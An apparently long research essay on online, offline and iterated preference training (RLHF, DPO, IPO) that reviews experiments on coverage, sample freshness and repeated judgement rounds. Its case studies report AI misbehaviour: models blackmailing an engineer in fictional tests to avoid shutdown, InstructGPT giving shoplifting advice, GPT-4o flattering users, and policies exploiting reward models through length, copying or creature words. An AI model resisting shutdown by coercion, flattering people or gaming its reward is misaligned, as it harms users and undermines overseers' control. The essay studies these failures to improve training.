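A possible case of misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues shows why relabelling is useful. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful questions, so informative answers were always rewarded. But OpenAI had told labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the model had not misgeneralized. Labelling some similar questions under the original guidelines could have settled this. One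 of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

### Claude with tools

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues later investigated why.

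Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user and involved no tools, but the tests had the model use tools on its own. The researchers considered whether any part of training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but concluded that this gap in the safety data was largely responsible. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness reduced the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if training had rewarded it. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs improved its behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

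The researchers also believe that the preference model used for RLHF was poorly calibrated for situations like those in the tests. They tried to correct the misaligned model by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests. When a language model selected the examples, misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with the preference model worked even less well. This is only indirect evidence of distribution shift, because the researchers didn't publish how often the preference model agreed with careful human judges on chats and on tasks with tools.

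The case fits the first premise well, since chat judgements had left the model's conduct with tools largely unspecified. It also fits the third, because tests limited to chat would have missed the problem. The behaviour was competent, too, and the model often gave reasons for it. The second premise fits poorly. The model resorted to blackmail because people gave it a new kind of task that the safety data did not yet adequately cover, not because training on one round of comparisons had moved the policy there. The coverage gap was between tasks, and could have arisen without any change in the generator.

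The remedy also suggests that training data can help with a coverage gap without closely resembling the missing cases. In one dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them without using tools. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The advice looked much less like the tests, but the researchers think it taught the model the reasons for good behaviour, which carried over.

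### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

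Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. This resembles the row of the table where ordinary judges approve and careful ones don't, so the most likely cause is the judges or a reward that relied on them too heavily. If OpenAI is right that its main reward signal still discouraged flattery, the other rewards outweighed it, which would be a specification error. A coverage gap may have made things worse, but OpenAI published no relabelled comparisons or reward scores that could show this.

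The case still supports the reply to the objection about testing. OpenAI tested the current model with real users, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The behaviour was also fluent and consistent, which helped it pass.

### Goblins from one version to the next

A more recent case is trivial in subject but closer to a problem that passes between rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

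OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward never applied to those without it.

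The habit began with a fault in the reward, which favored creature words, so its origin fits misspecification better than a coverage gap. Its spread is closer to a coverage gap, because the reward covered one kind of prompt and the policy carried what it had learned to others. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes how a model's own outputs can feed a habit back into later training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

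Mentioning goblins is a verbal tic, hardly a goal, and people could recognize it without any expertise. Even so, OpenAI took several model versions to find the cause, and GPT-5.5 had already started training by then.

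## What separates online from offline training

Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does in its original form. Researchers use "online" for two different setups. In one, the policy generates new samples during training, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons scores them. In the other, people or an independent judge also compare the new samples, which adds information about preferences that the first setup lacks.

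Definitions of online training vary, even within one company. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training online only if developers collect more preference data during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind call training online if the policy trains on its own current samples, although their reward model never changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also from Google DeepMind, calls the same arrangement "offline RLHF".

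| Method | Who writes the responses | Who scores them | New samples | New judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The original generator | The original judges | No | No |
| Standard RLHF | The current policy | A reward model trained on earlier comparisons | Yes | No |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | The current policy | A separate language model | Yes | Yes, from an AI |
| Repeated collection | The latest policy | People or another independent judge | Yes | Yes |

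*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) describes a form of online DPO in which a stronger language model compares pairs of responses from the current policy. Its judgements count as new because its mistakes don't come from gaps in the earlier preference data. But the stronger model is also fixed, and may judge badly when the policy's responses become unfamiliar to it.

In the earlier example of correct and confident answers, the reward model scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one. If the policy writes 10,000 new pairs of this kind, the reward model will make the same mistake on all of them. People judging just 100 of those pairs will pick the right answer about 88 times, which will make the mistake obvious.

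New samples can't correct a reward model by themselves, then. They can still improve training, as Tang and colleagues found.

### The same comparisons and the same loss

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and users' votes between pairs of chatbots on the Chat Arena site. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. To train the online policy, the researchers first trained a smaller *proxy* preference model on the same labels to predict which of two responses is better. The proxy then labelled pairs of responses that the online policy generated during training. The proxy and both policies had 770 million parameters.

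Both policies used the same loss, a relative of DPO's called IPO:

[log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − log(policy(B) / reference(B)) − 1/(2β)]².

Here A is the preferred response and B the rejected one. Training tries to raise the log-odds of A over B by a set amount, 5 nats at β = 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 148. (The paper's main text prints the target as β/2, but its appendix and its description of β fit 1/(2β).) The only difference between online and offline training was where the pairs came from.

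A policy that moves further has more opportunity both to improve and to overoptimise, so the researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed baseline, with the gold model judging responses to 2,048 prompts. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method, but used one fixed configuration for the online method.

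Quality rose and then fell with both methods. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two.

This result was not guaranteed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online agent can observe true rewards that are unavailable to an offline agent. Here, the proxy was trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy, and its labels were only predictions of what the gold model would choose.

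Those predictions also became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. Tang and colleagues checked them at ten points during training, using about 64 pairs each time, so each accuracy estimate has a standard error of around six percentage points. They suggest that the falling accuracy partly explains why the online policy's quality eventually declined. Online sampling therefore helped without removing the reward model's extrapolation errors.

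### Does coverage explain the gap?

One possible explanation is that online training covers more responses. The online policy generated about 128,000 pairs (32 per step for 4,000 steps), and it kept changing as it generated them.

To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. Training offline on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. When they shuffled the same labeled pairs and trained again from the same starting policy, performance barely improved on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data came close to online performance. Light shuffling did not reduce quality, but heavier shuffling did.

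A weaker policy wrote the early pairs in the saved data, which may have limited training. To test this, the researchers built another dataset entirely from the final online policy's responses, labeled by the gold model. An offline policy trained on this dataset improved only slightly and still had a low win rate.

They also tried pairs from different stages of the online run:

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
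|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting policy | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | Comparable, with the better choice depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Win rate stays low |

The original responses were close to the starting policy because the researchers had fine-tuned that policy on both responses in every pair. It seems that at least one response in each pair must resemble what the starting policy writes. A bigger contrast between the two responses didn't help if both were far from the starting policy's output.

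In theory, IPO should favour responses that beat the generator's, so a better generator should lead to a better policy. This result assumes the generator has some chance of giving every possible response. In practice, the final online policy gives only a narrow range of responses, and comparisons among them provide little guidance on the starting policy's mistakes.

These tests count against the idea that a sufficiently varied dataset can replace online sampling. They don't rule out coverage, in the sense of density ratios, as an explanation for the difference between online and offline training, because datasets with equal coverage overall can still differ in coverage at individual training steps.

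Suppose an online run has ten stages of equal length, and the policy writes different responses in each. In the original order, every pair compares responses that the policy currently writes. After shuffling, only a tenth of each batch does, and the rest compares responses that the policy no longer writes or doesn't write yet. The shuffled dataset as a whole still covers all ten policies reasonably well, with density ratios of at most 10.

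An offline policy trained on the shuffled data may also end up different from all ten policies in the online run. If it starts producing strange responses, the dataset may contain no pair that discourages them. In online training, such responses can appear in the next batch, where the proxy may reject them.

Song and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, since the shuffled data don't cover every policy that training might produce. But the theorem bounds a method's worst-case performance, which isn't enough to determine what caused a gap between two particular runs. The gap may also depend on the order of the updates or on training stopping before it reaches the best solution.

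### Other clues to the cause

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline policies were worse at telling good responses from bad, and found that they were better on the original comparisons. Rankings based on the offline policies' implied rewards agreed with the gold model on 60% to 70% of the original pairs, compared with slightly under 50% for the online policies. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline policies accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

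As in the earlier DPO experiment with one-token responses, the preferred responses in the original data became less probable. This happened in every set-up, and the drop was largest in offline training. Only online training draws samples from the policy, and these show which responses gain the lost probability.

The loss function affects how much the order of the data matters. When the researchers replaced IPO with simply imitating each preferred response, offline training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. One possible reason is that a good response is worth imitating no matter when the policy wrote it. A rejected response from early in the run, however, may already be rare by the end, and IPO can reduce its loss by making that response even rarer, which hardly changes what the policy writes.

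When policies were scaled up to 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but more slowly. Coverage of the whole dataset may therefore explain more of the difference between offline and online training in larger models, although even the largest policy tested was small by current standards.

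For these models, new samples improved training without new judgements, and the same pairs in random order usually didn't give the same benefit. The role of timing is well supported, because heavy shuffling did harm while mild shuffling didn't. Offline policies may have done worse because they drifted into responses that no pair covered, but this is only an inference. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how much probability those policies gave to responses outside the shuffled data, which would have tested this more directly.

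### How often to refresh the samples

If a little shuffling does no harm, developers may not need new samples at every step. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *semi-online* DPO. A copy of the policy generates the samples, and the developers update the copy every s training steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never updated.

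They trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for mathematics and chat. A program checked the mathematical answers. For chat, a fixed reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that favours responses scoring above the average for their prompt.

The first three columns below give accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two give results on chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. (The paper's column headings for chat are out of order, so these figures follow its later results for the same models.)

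| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
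| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

For mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it every step. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of four to seven points, so differences between them are weak evidence, but the other two tests show the same pattern more reliably.

For chat, s = 10 achieved about 93% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it achieved about 40% with GPT-4o as the judge and 97% with an older version of GPT-4, so the shortfall under GPT-4o may be due more to the judge than to the training. Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable for chat, where one pass through the training prompts took 32 steps.

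In mathematics, the checker judged every new sample afresh and was nearly always correct. In chat, offline and online training used the same fixed reward model, so the 23-point gain on AlpacaEval came without any new judgements. Unlike Tang and colleagues, the researchers did not compare policies at equal KL divergence. In some settings they updated the reference policy along with the generator, which lets the policy move further from its starting point and may explain part of the online advantage.

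New samples also gave the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model. Chat responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. To account for this, the researchers used length-adjusted rewards to choose the final version of each model.

Online training on chat prompts alone had a worse side effect, reducing accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts raised accuracy to 57.3% and still improved the chat results. Even fresh samples only cover responses to the prompts that developers include.

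### When other models' responses help

A policy can also learn from responses it would not have written. Researchers usually call a policy's own responses *on-policy* data and other models' responses *off-policy* data, but these definitions also vary. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from the current policy or a recent version of it as on-policy. Li and Khashabi also count responses from the starting model, even if training never refreshes them.

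Li and Khashabi compared on-policy and off-policy data using DPO. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback's pool of models, and the on-policy responses came from the model they were about to train. The same reward model labelled both sets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy data raised the win rate by 5.7 points more than off-policy data on mathematics and 7.0 points more on coding. Off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. Each category is only part of one benchmark, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

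Mixing the two sources equally worked better than using either alone, for the same number of pairs. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Responses in the training pairs | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models' | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| Starting model's | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each source | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The mixture also beat HyPO, Song and colleagues' method of adding a KL penalty on new samples, which reached 18.1% and 27.9%.

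Greater variety alone doesn't explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied by sampling more randomly, its win rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4%. Both methods also made the responses worse. When they trained on selected parts of UltraFeedback, choosing the best responses usually worked better than choosing those the starting model was most likely to write.

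*AIR* (2025) reports a similar benefit from combining sources within each pair. Pairing one of the starting model's responses with each of four external ones scored 1.38 points higher than using only external responses, and 2.56 points higher than using only the model's own. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that having at least one response close to the starting policy helps. Such a pair compares a response the policy would write with one it might not produce by itself.

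The best source of responses also depends on how good the policy already is. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral 7B model that had learned only from written examples improved much more when trained on responses from the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, which had already gone through fuller training, did better with their own responses.

The Mistral result seems to conflict with that of Tang and colleagues, who failed to improve a policy using a stronger policy's responses. The two experiments used different models, losses and measures of success, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, Tang and colleagues' result is weak evidence for a general rule against learning from stronger models.

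A larger set of experiments suggests how response quality and distance from the policy trade off. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. Most methods did best with the original responses in the Magpie-Air dataset, which came from a better model than the ones being trained. UltraFeedback's original responses were worse than what the starting models could write, and most methods did best when trained on the starting model's own samples instead.

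The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. Matrenok and colleagues' new method learns from individually scored responses instead of pairs. On Magpie-Air, it did better with the starting model's samples at β = 0.1 and with the stronger model's responses at β = 0.003. The second combination gave the highest reward overall. A weak penalty lets the policy move far enough to imitate better answers. The researchers warn that so low a β suits narrow benchmarks but would be unstable in large training projects, because the policy would often face situations unlike its training data.

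So there is good evidence for including some of the policy's own responses, and much less for training only on them. However, existing reward models labeled the responses in all these mixtures. The experiments show which responses are useful for training when the reward model is reasonably good, but they don't test whether a mixture would help correct the reward model.

### What new judgements add

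The earliest studies of online and offline training looked at when judgements were collected. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on simulated tasks and Atari games using comparisons of their behaviour. One experiment collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. The reward model then learned only part of what people wanted, because early play contained too little information about the behaviour that mattered later. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

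Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* tested the same idea with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Offline and online training both used new samples from the policy. In the offline version, people compared only the original model's responses. In the online version, they also compared responses from the policy as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

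Collecting new judgements during training made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a happy or descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline versions tied on happiness, and people preferred the online version 52% of the time on descriptiveness. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the online version 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The style tasks may have needed very little data, according to the paper.

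These results came from few training runs. On Reddit posts, people preferred a model trained with 30,000 labels to one trained with 60,000, 60% to 40%, which shows how much chance could affect such comparisons. The benefit for summaries is plausible, especially because it appeared in two datasets, but its size is uncertain.

The same study showed that new judgements can reinforce the judges' own shortcuts. The online model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is a quick sign of accuracy.

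Continuous collection was also hard to manage. A bug in one part of the system could stop the whole system, and labels from careless workers could enter training before anyone noticed. The researchers recommended collecting comparisons in batches and freezing the reward model between batches, much like the rounds described earlier.

"Efficient Exploration at Scale" returned to continuous collection with a much larger model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Its "offline" method was standard RLHF, with comparisons only from the starting policy. Its online methods collected 64 new comparisons at a time and updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch.

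The most successful version also chose which responses to compare. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt, used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to predict the outcome of every comparison, and picked the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it might pair "positive" with "neutral" rather than with another wording of "positive".

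The best online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what standard RLHF achieved with 200,000. The study also tested periodic RLHF, which collects 25,600 comparisons per round, so the online method matched that result before periodic RLHF would have finished its first round. The paper predicts a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed at the one-million scale, but this is extrapolated from the smaller experiments.

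The tenfold saving can't all be attributed to fresh judgements, because the method also chose more informative pairs and changed the policy update. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even with new judgements arriving. The method prevented this by adding a small positive amount to the training signal for every response used in an update.

The "human" choices in these experiments came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model trained on real human feedback. It returned choices immediately, and its preferences stayed the same throughout. The experiments therefore show how much a learner can gain from prompt, consistent feedback, but they don't include the delays and quality-control problems that made continuous collection from people difficult in 2019.

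## What collecting new rounds repairs

Most developers who collect new judgements do so in rounds. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early explanation of what the rounds were for. They found that their reward model became less reliable at high scores and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good replies, so they had crowdworkers compare replies from the best policies they had trained so far. Because preference training makes a policy's replies less varied, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

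Another experiment tested whether the benefit came only from having more data. One policy was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of replies by the earliest models, and another on a dataset of the same size split evenly between the earliest models, a version that filtered replies with a reward model, and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The prompts and the pool of crowdworkers also differed between the two datasets, so the choice of models that generated the replies may not explain the whole preference.

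The new rounds did not remove the distribution shift. Crowdworkers' ratings of the later policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the discrepancy to the shift. The final reward model was trained on data from all three sources, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons still fell from 74% for the earliest models to 70% for the filtered version and 67% for the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues take this drop as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart.

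### The ideal case

Under favourable conditions, each round makes the next one more informative. Kim and colleagues prove this for policies that reweight the reference policy using a fixed list of features φ:

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × e^(θ · φ(x, y)).

The weights θ determine the policy. The target is the best policy under the usual KL-penalized objective, and r is the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's. C(r) is the worst feature-coverage constant for the target among all generators within distance r of it. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so a generator close to the target must cover it well, but coverage may be very poor farther away.

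Suppose the current policy generates n comparisons and DPO trains on them. With high probability, the new distance is at most

√(a × C(r) / n),

where a stands for the other factors in the proof. The table shows how this works with made-up values: a starting distance of 4, a/n = 0.0025, and C(r) at its upper limit of e^(2r).

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
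| 1 | 4.00 | 2,981 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 235 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

All four batches are the same size, but the later ones are more useful because they come from better generators. If all four had come from the starting policy, the bound would only have fallen to 2.73/√4, or about 1.4. The first batch also has to be large enough for the proof to guarantee any progress. With a quarter as many comparisons, the bound after round one would be 5.5, which is larger than the starting distance.

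Kim and colleagues compare how many judgements each approach needs to bring the distance below ε. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the totals are:

- Comparisons from the starting policy only: C / ε²
- New comparisons in every round: the larger of C × log(R/ε) and R² / ε²

R is the limit on the starting distance, and C is the coverage constant at that distance. With R = 5, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, collecting data from the starting policy alone would take a million comparisons, while collecting new rounds would take about 39,000. At ε = 0.01, the totals are 100 million and 250,000. High precision requires many comparisons either way, but with new rounds, poor coverage no longer multiplies the number that precision requires.

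Both approaches still need about C comparisons at the start, because judges can't learn about good responses that the starting policy almost never gives. The theory also suggests that developers could collect large batches of comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when they want precision, with smaller batches in between.

A better choice of responses can remove the dependence on C. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed *optimal design*, a distribution over prompts and responses chosen to minimize the largest uncertainty about any response. If a prompt has three responses with no features in common, the design picks each of them a third of the time. A response that the current policy gives 1% of the time would then make up about 17% of the mixed batch. Two rounds are enough, with roughly dR²/ε² comparisons in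 total, where d is the number of features.

However, computing the design requires a known list of features and a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt. That is feasible for three responses but not for the 10^235 or so that a language model could give. The paper's experiments don't test the design.

### How far the ideal case applies

The proof for ordinary rounds makes several strong assumptions. The target policy must be exactly expressible with the chosen features, and its responses must vary in every feature direction. Judges must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same underlying reward in every round. If their preferences are mistaken, the policy will converge on them anyway. The first batch must also exceed the threshold, which includes a constant in the thousands even in favourable cases, so a developer can't use the theory to decide how many comparisons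 to collect.

Kim and colleagues tested the practical prediction on the TL;DR summarization task, using a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters as the policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. One version of DPO generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds. The other made five passes over the pairs from round one. Over five runs, the version that collected new pairs improved much more, while the other stopped improving early and sometimes got worse after its first pass.

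This result agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of better coverage. The version with new rounds received five times as many judgements, whereas the theory compares approaches that use the same total.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat, again with a fixed reward model as the judge. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent. REBEL fits the policy's log-odds to differences in reward.

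| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| REBEL | 32.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL, corrected | 32.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

DPO without new rounds reached 41.3% after three passes over its data. DPO with new rounds overtook it in round two, although the gains from new rounds shrank from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, DPO with new rounds scored lower, at 55.5 compared with 57.2 without them.

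REBEL's decline shows how a series of rounds can go too far even with a fixed judge. It uses the previous policy as the reference in each round, so the effects of the reward accumulate. After K rounds, the ideal result is

policy(y | x) ∝ original reference(y | x) × e^(K × reward / β).

Five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02, and with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring response. The corrected version subtracts the part of the reward that the policy has already learned. Kim and colleagues predicted REBEL's decline, but the decline was less than one point, and they give no margin of error for the chat results.

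### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed test of repeated rounds, simulating the whole process with AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for this kind of experiment. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the judge was a gold reward model with 7 billion, and the reward models used to train the policy had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

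Because the prompts came from the same set and the judge never changed, neither could explain an improvement between rounds. Some versions also kept the number of comparisons constant, so only their source changed.

The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so moving 200 nats from the reference policy reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. The experiment therefore shows what happens when almost nothing restrains the policy, and a developer who stops training earlier would see less overoptimisation.

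After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By round four, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, however the researchers combined the data. This was true even when they trained each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. The round-four reward model then had no more data than the round-one model, so the new generators must have helped. This version is the cleanest test of the generator's effect, but the researchers ran it with only four seeds.

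When the researchers pooled all the data and restarted the policy each round, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated rounds also suggests diminishing gains. If the benefit grows with the natural log of the number of rounds, the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The simulation doesn't test this formula directly, though, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy.

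### A mismatch that averages can hide

Average scores can agree even when a reward model is wrong about the best-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. They first rescaled each reward model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that arbitrary differences in scale would not count. They then calculated the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

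MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(r, g).

Here r and r′ are scores from the trained reward model, and g and g′ are gold scores. The similarity function k equals 1 when two scores are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel out.

In every round, the mismatch first fell as the policy's responses came to resemble those the judge had compared. It then rose at high KL divergence, most quickly in round one. This pattern would be expected from the data's coverage, because the policy started each round at the reference policy, moved through the kinds of responses in its reward model's data, and then went beyond them. New rounds moved the well-covered region further from the reference policy, but a policy could still leave it.

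MMD compares distributions of scores, not the scores of individual responses, so it can miss ranking errors. Suppose the gold model scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trained model scores the same responses 4, 3, 2 and 1. The two distributions are identical, so MMD is zero even though the ranking is reversed. A low MMD therefore doesn't show that a reward model is accurate, though a rising one is a useful sign of trouble.

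Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated rounds may not converge. A reward model is *stable* if training a policy against it, then retraining the reward model on comparisons from that policy, would produce the same reward model. Known results guarantee steady progress towards a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, as in the earlier example of two answers with nearly equal rewards.

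### Why old comparisons still matter

Wolf and colleagues tried training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, on a total of 1,000 comparisons sampled from every round, or on the latest round alone. Training on all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample was only slightly better than the latest round alone.

By round four, the pooled dataset was four times as large as either alternative, so much of its advantage may come from its size. The small benefit of the mixed sample is better evidence that old comparisons are themselves useful. A developer who has already paid for the comparisons has little reason to discard them, except that training on a growing dataset takes longer.

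When the models had 70 million parameters, combining reward models worked less well than pooling the data. Averaging the scores or parameters of all reward models trained so far did about as well as using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the pooled result by round four.

Old comparisons plausibly help even when new ones are available, because they cover faults that have since become rare. Suppose the reference policy dodges the question 20% of the time, and the comparisons from round one teach the reward model to deduct a point for dodging. At β = 0.1, the best policy lowers the odds of dodging by a factor of about 22,000. The judges in round two then see almost no dodging and spend their time on other faults, such as padding.

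A new reward model trained only on round two would have almost no evidence about dodging. If it did not penalize dodging and the policy restarted from the reference policy, the next policy would again dodge about 20% of the time. Training the reward model on the round-one comparisons as well would prevent this. Those comparisons are especially relevant after a restart, because the policy again produces the kinds of responses they cover.

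This explanation is an inference from how training works. Wolf and colleagues measured the quality of the policies, but not whether reward models trained on the latest data had stopped penalizing old mistakes. A pretrained model might also recognize dodging as a fault without recent comparisons. Developers could check by training a reward model only on the latest round and testing it on held-out comparisons from round one. Meta's batch-by-batch results can't settle the question, because Meta trained every reward model on all the earlier data.

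Some experiments do support keeping the full history. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a policy whose response was a list of ten numbers. The reward model, a small neural network, kept training as five new samples arrived at each of 4,000 steps. The policy approached the best possible response when all samples were kept, but keeping only the latest 1, 50 or 500 did not reliably prevent it from settling on a poor result.

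Even 500 samples covered only the last 100 steps, whereas the full history grew to 20,000 samples. As in the AlpacaFarm experiment, the benefit of the full history may come from more data as well as older data. A larger network also mostly solved the problem, even with only the latest 50 samples, so a long history may matter most when the reward model is too small to learn the true preferences.

There is less evidence from language models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model along with the policy. The policy did better when the reward model trained on both first-round preferences and comparisons between the new and previous policies' responses than when it trained on either alone. But the original reward model produced the first-round labels, so this experiment doesn't show the value of old human judgements.

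The same concern arises in image generation. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends an image reward model to newer generators and warns that direct fine-tuning on the new data may erase earlier preferences. Its training method is designed to limit how much each update disturbs what the model has already learned.

### Restarting the policy

Old comparisons are worth keeping, but it may be better not to start a new round of training from the old policy. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round: the reference policy, the previous round's policy, and a weighted average of the previous round's parameters before and after training. Starting from the reference policy was the most reliable.

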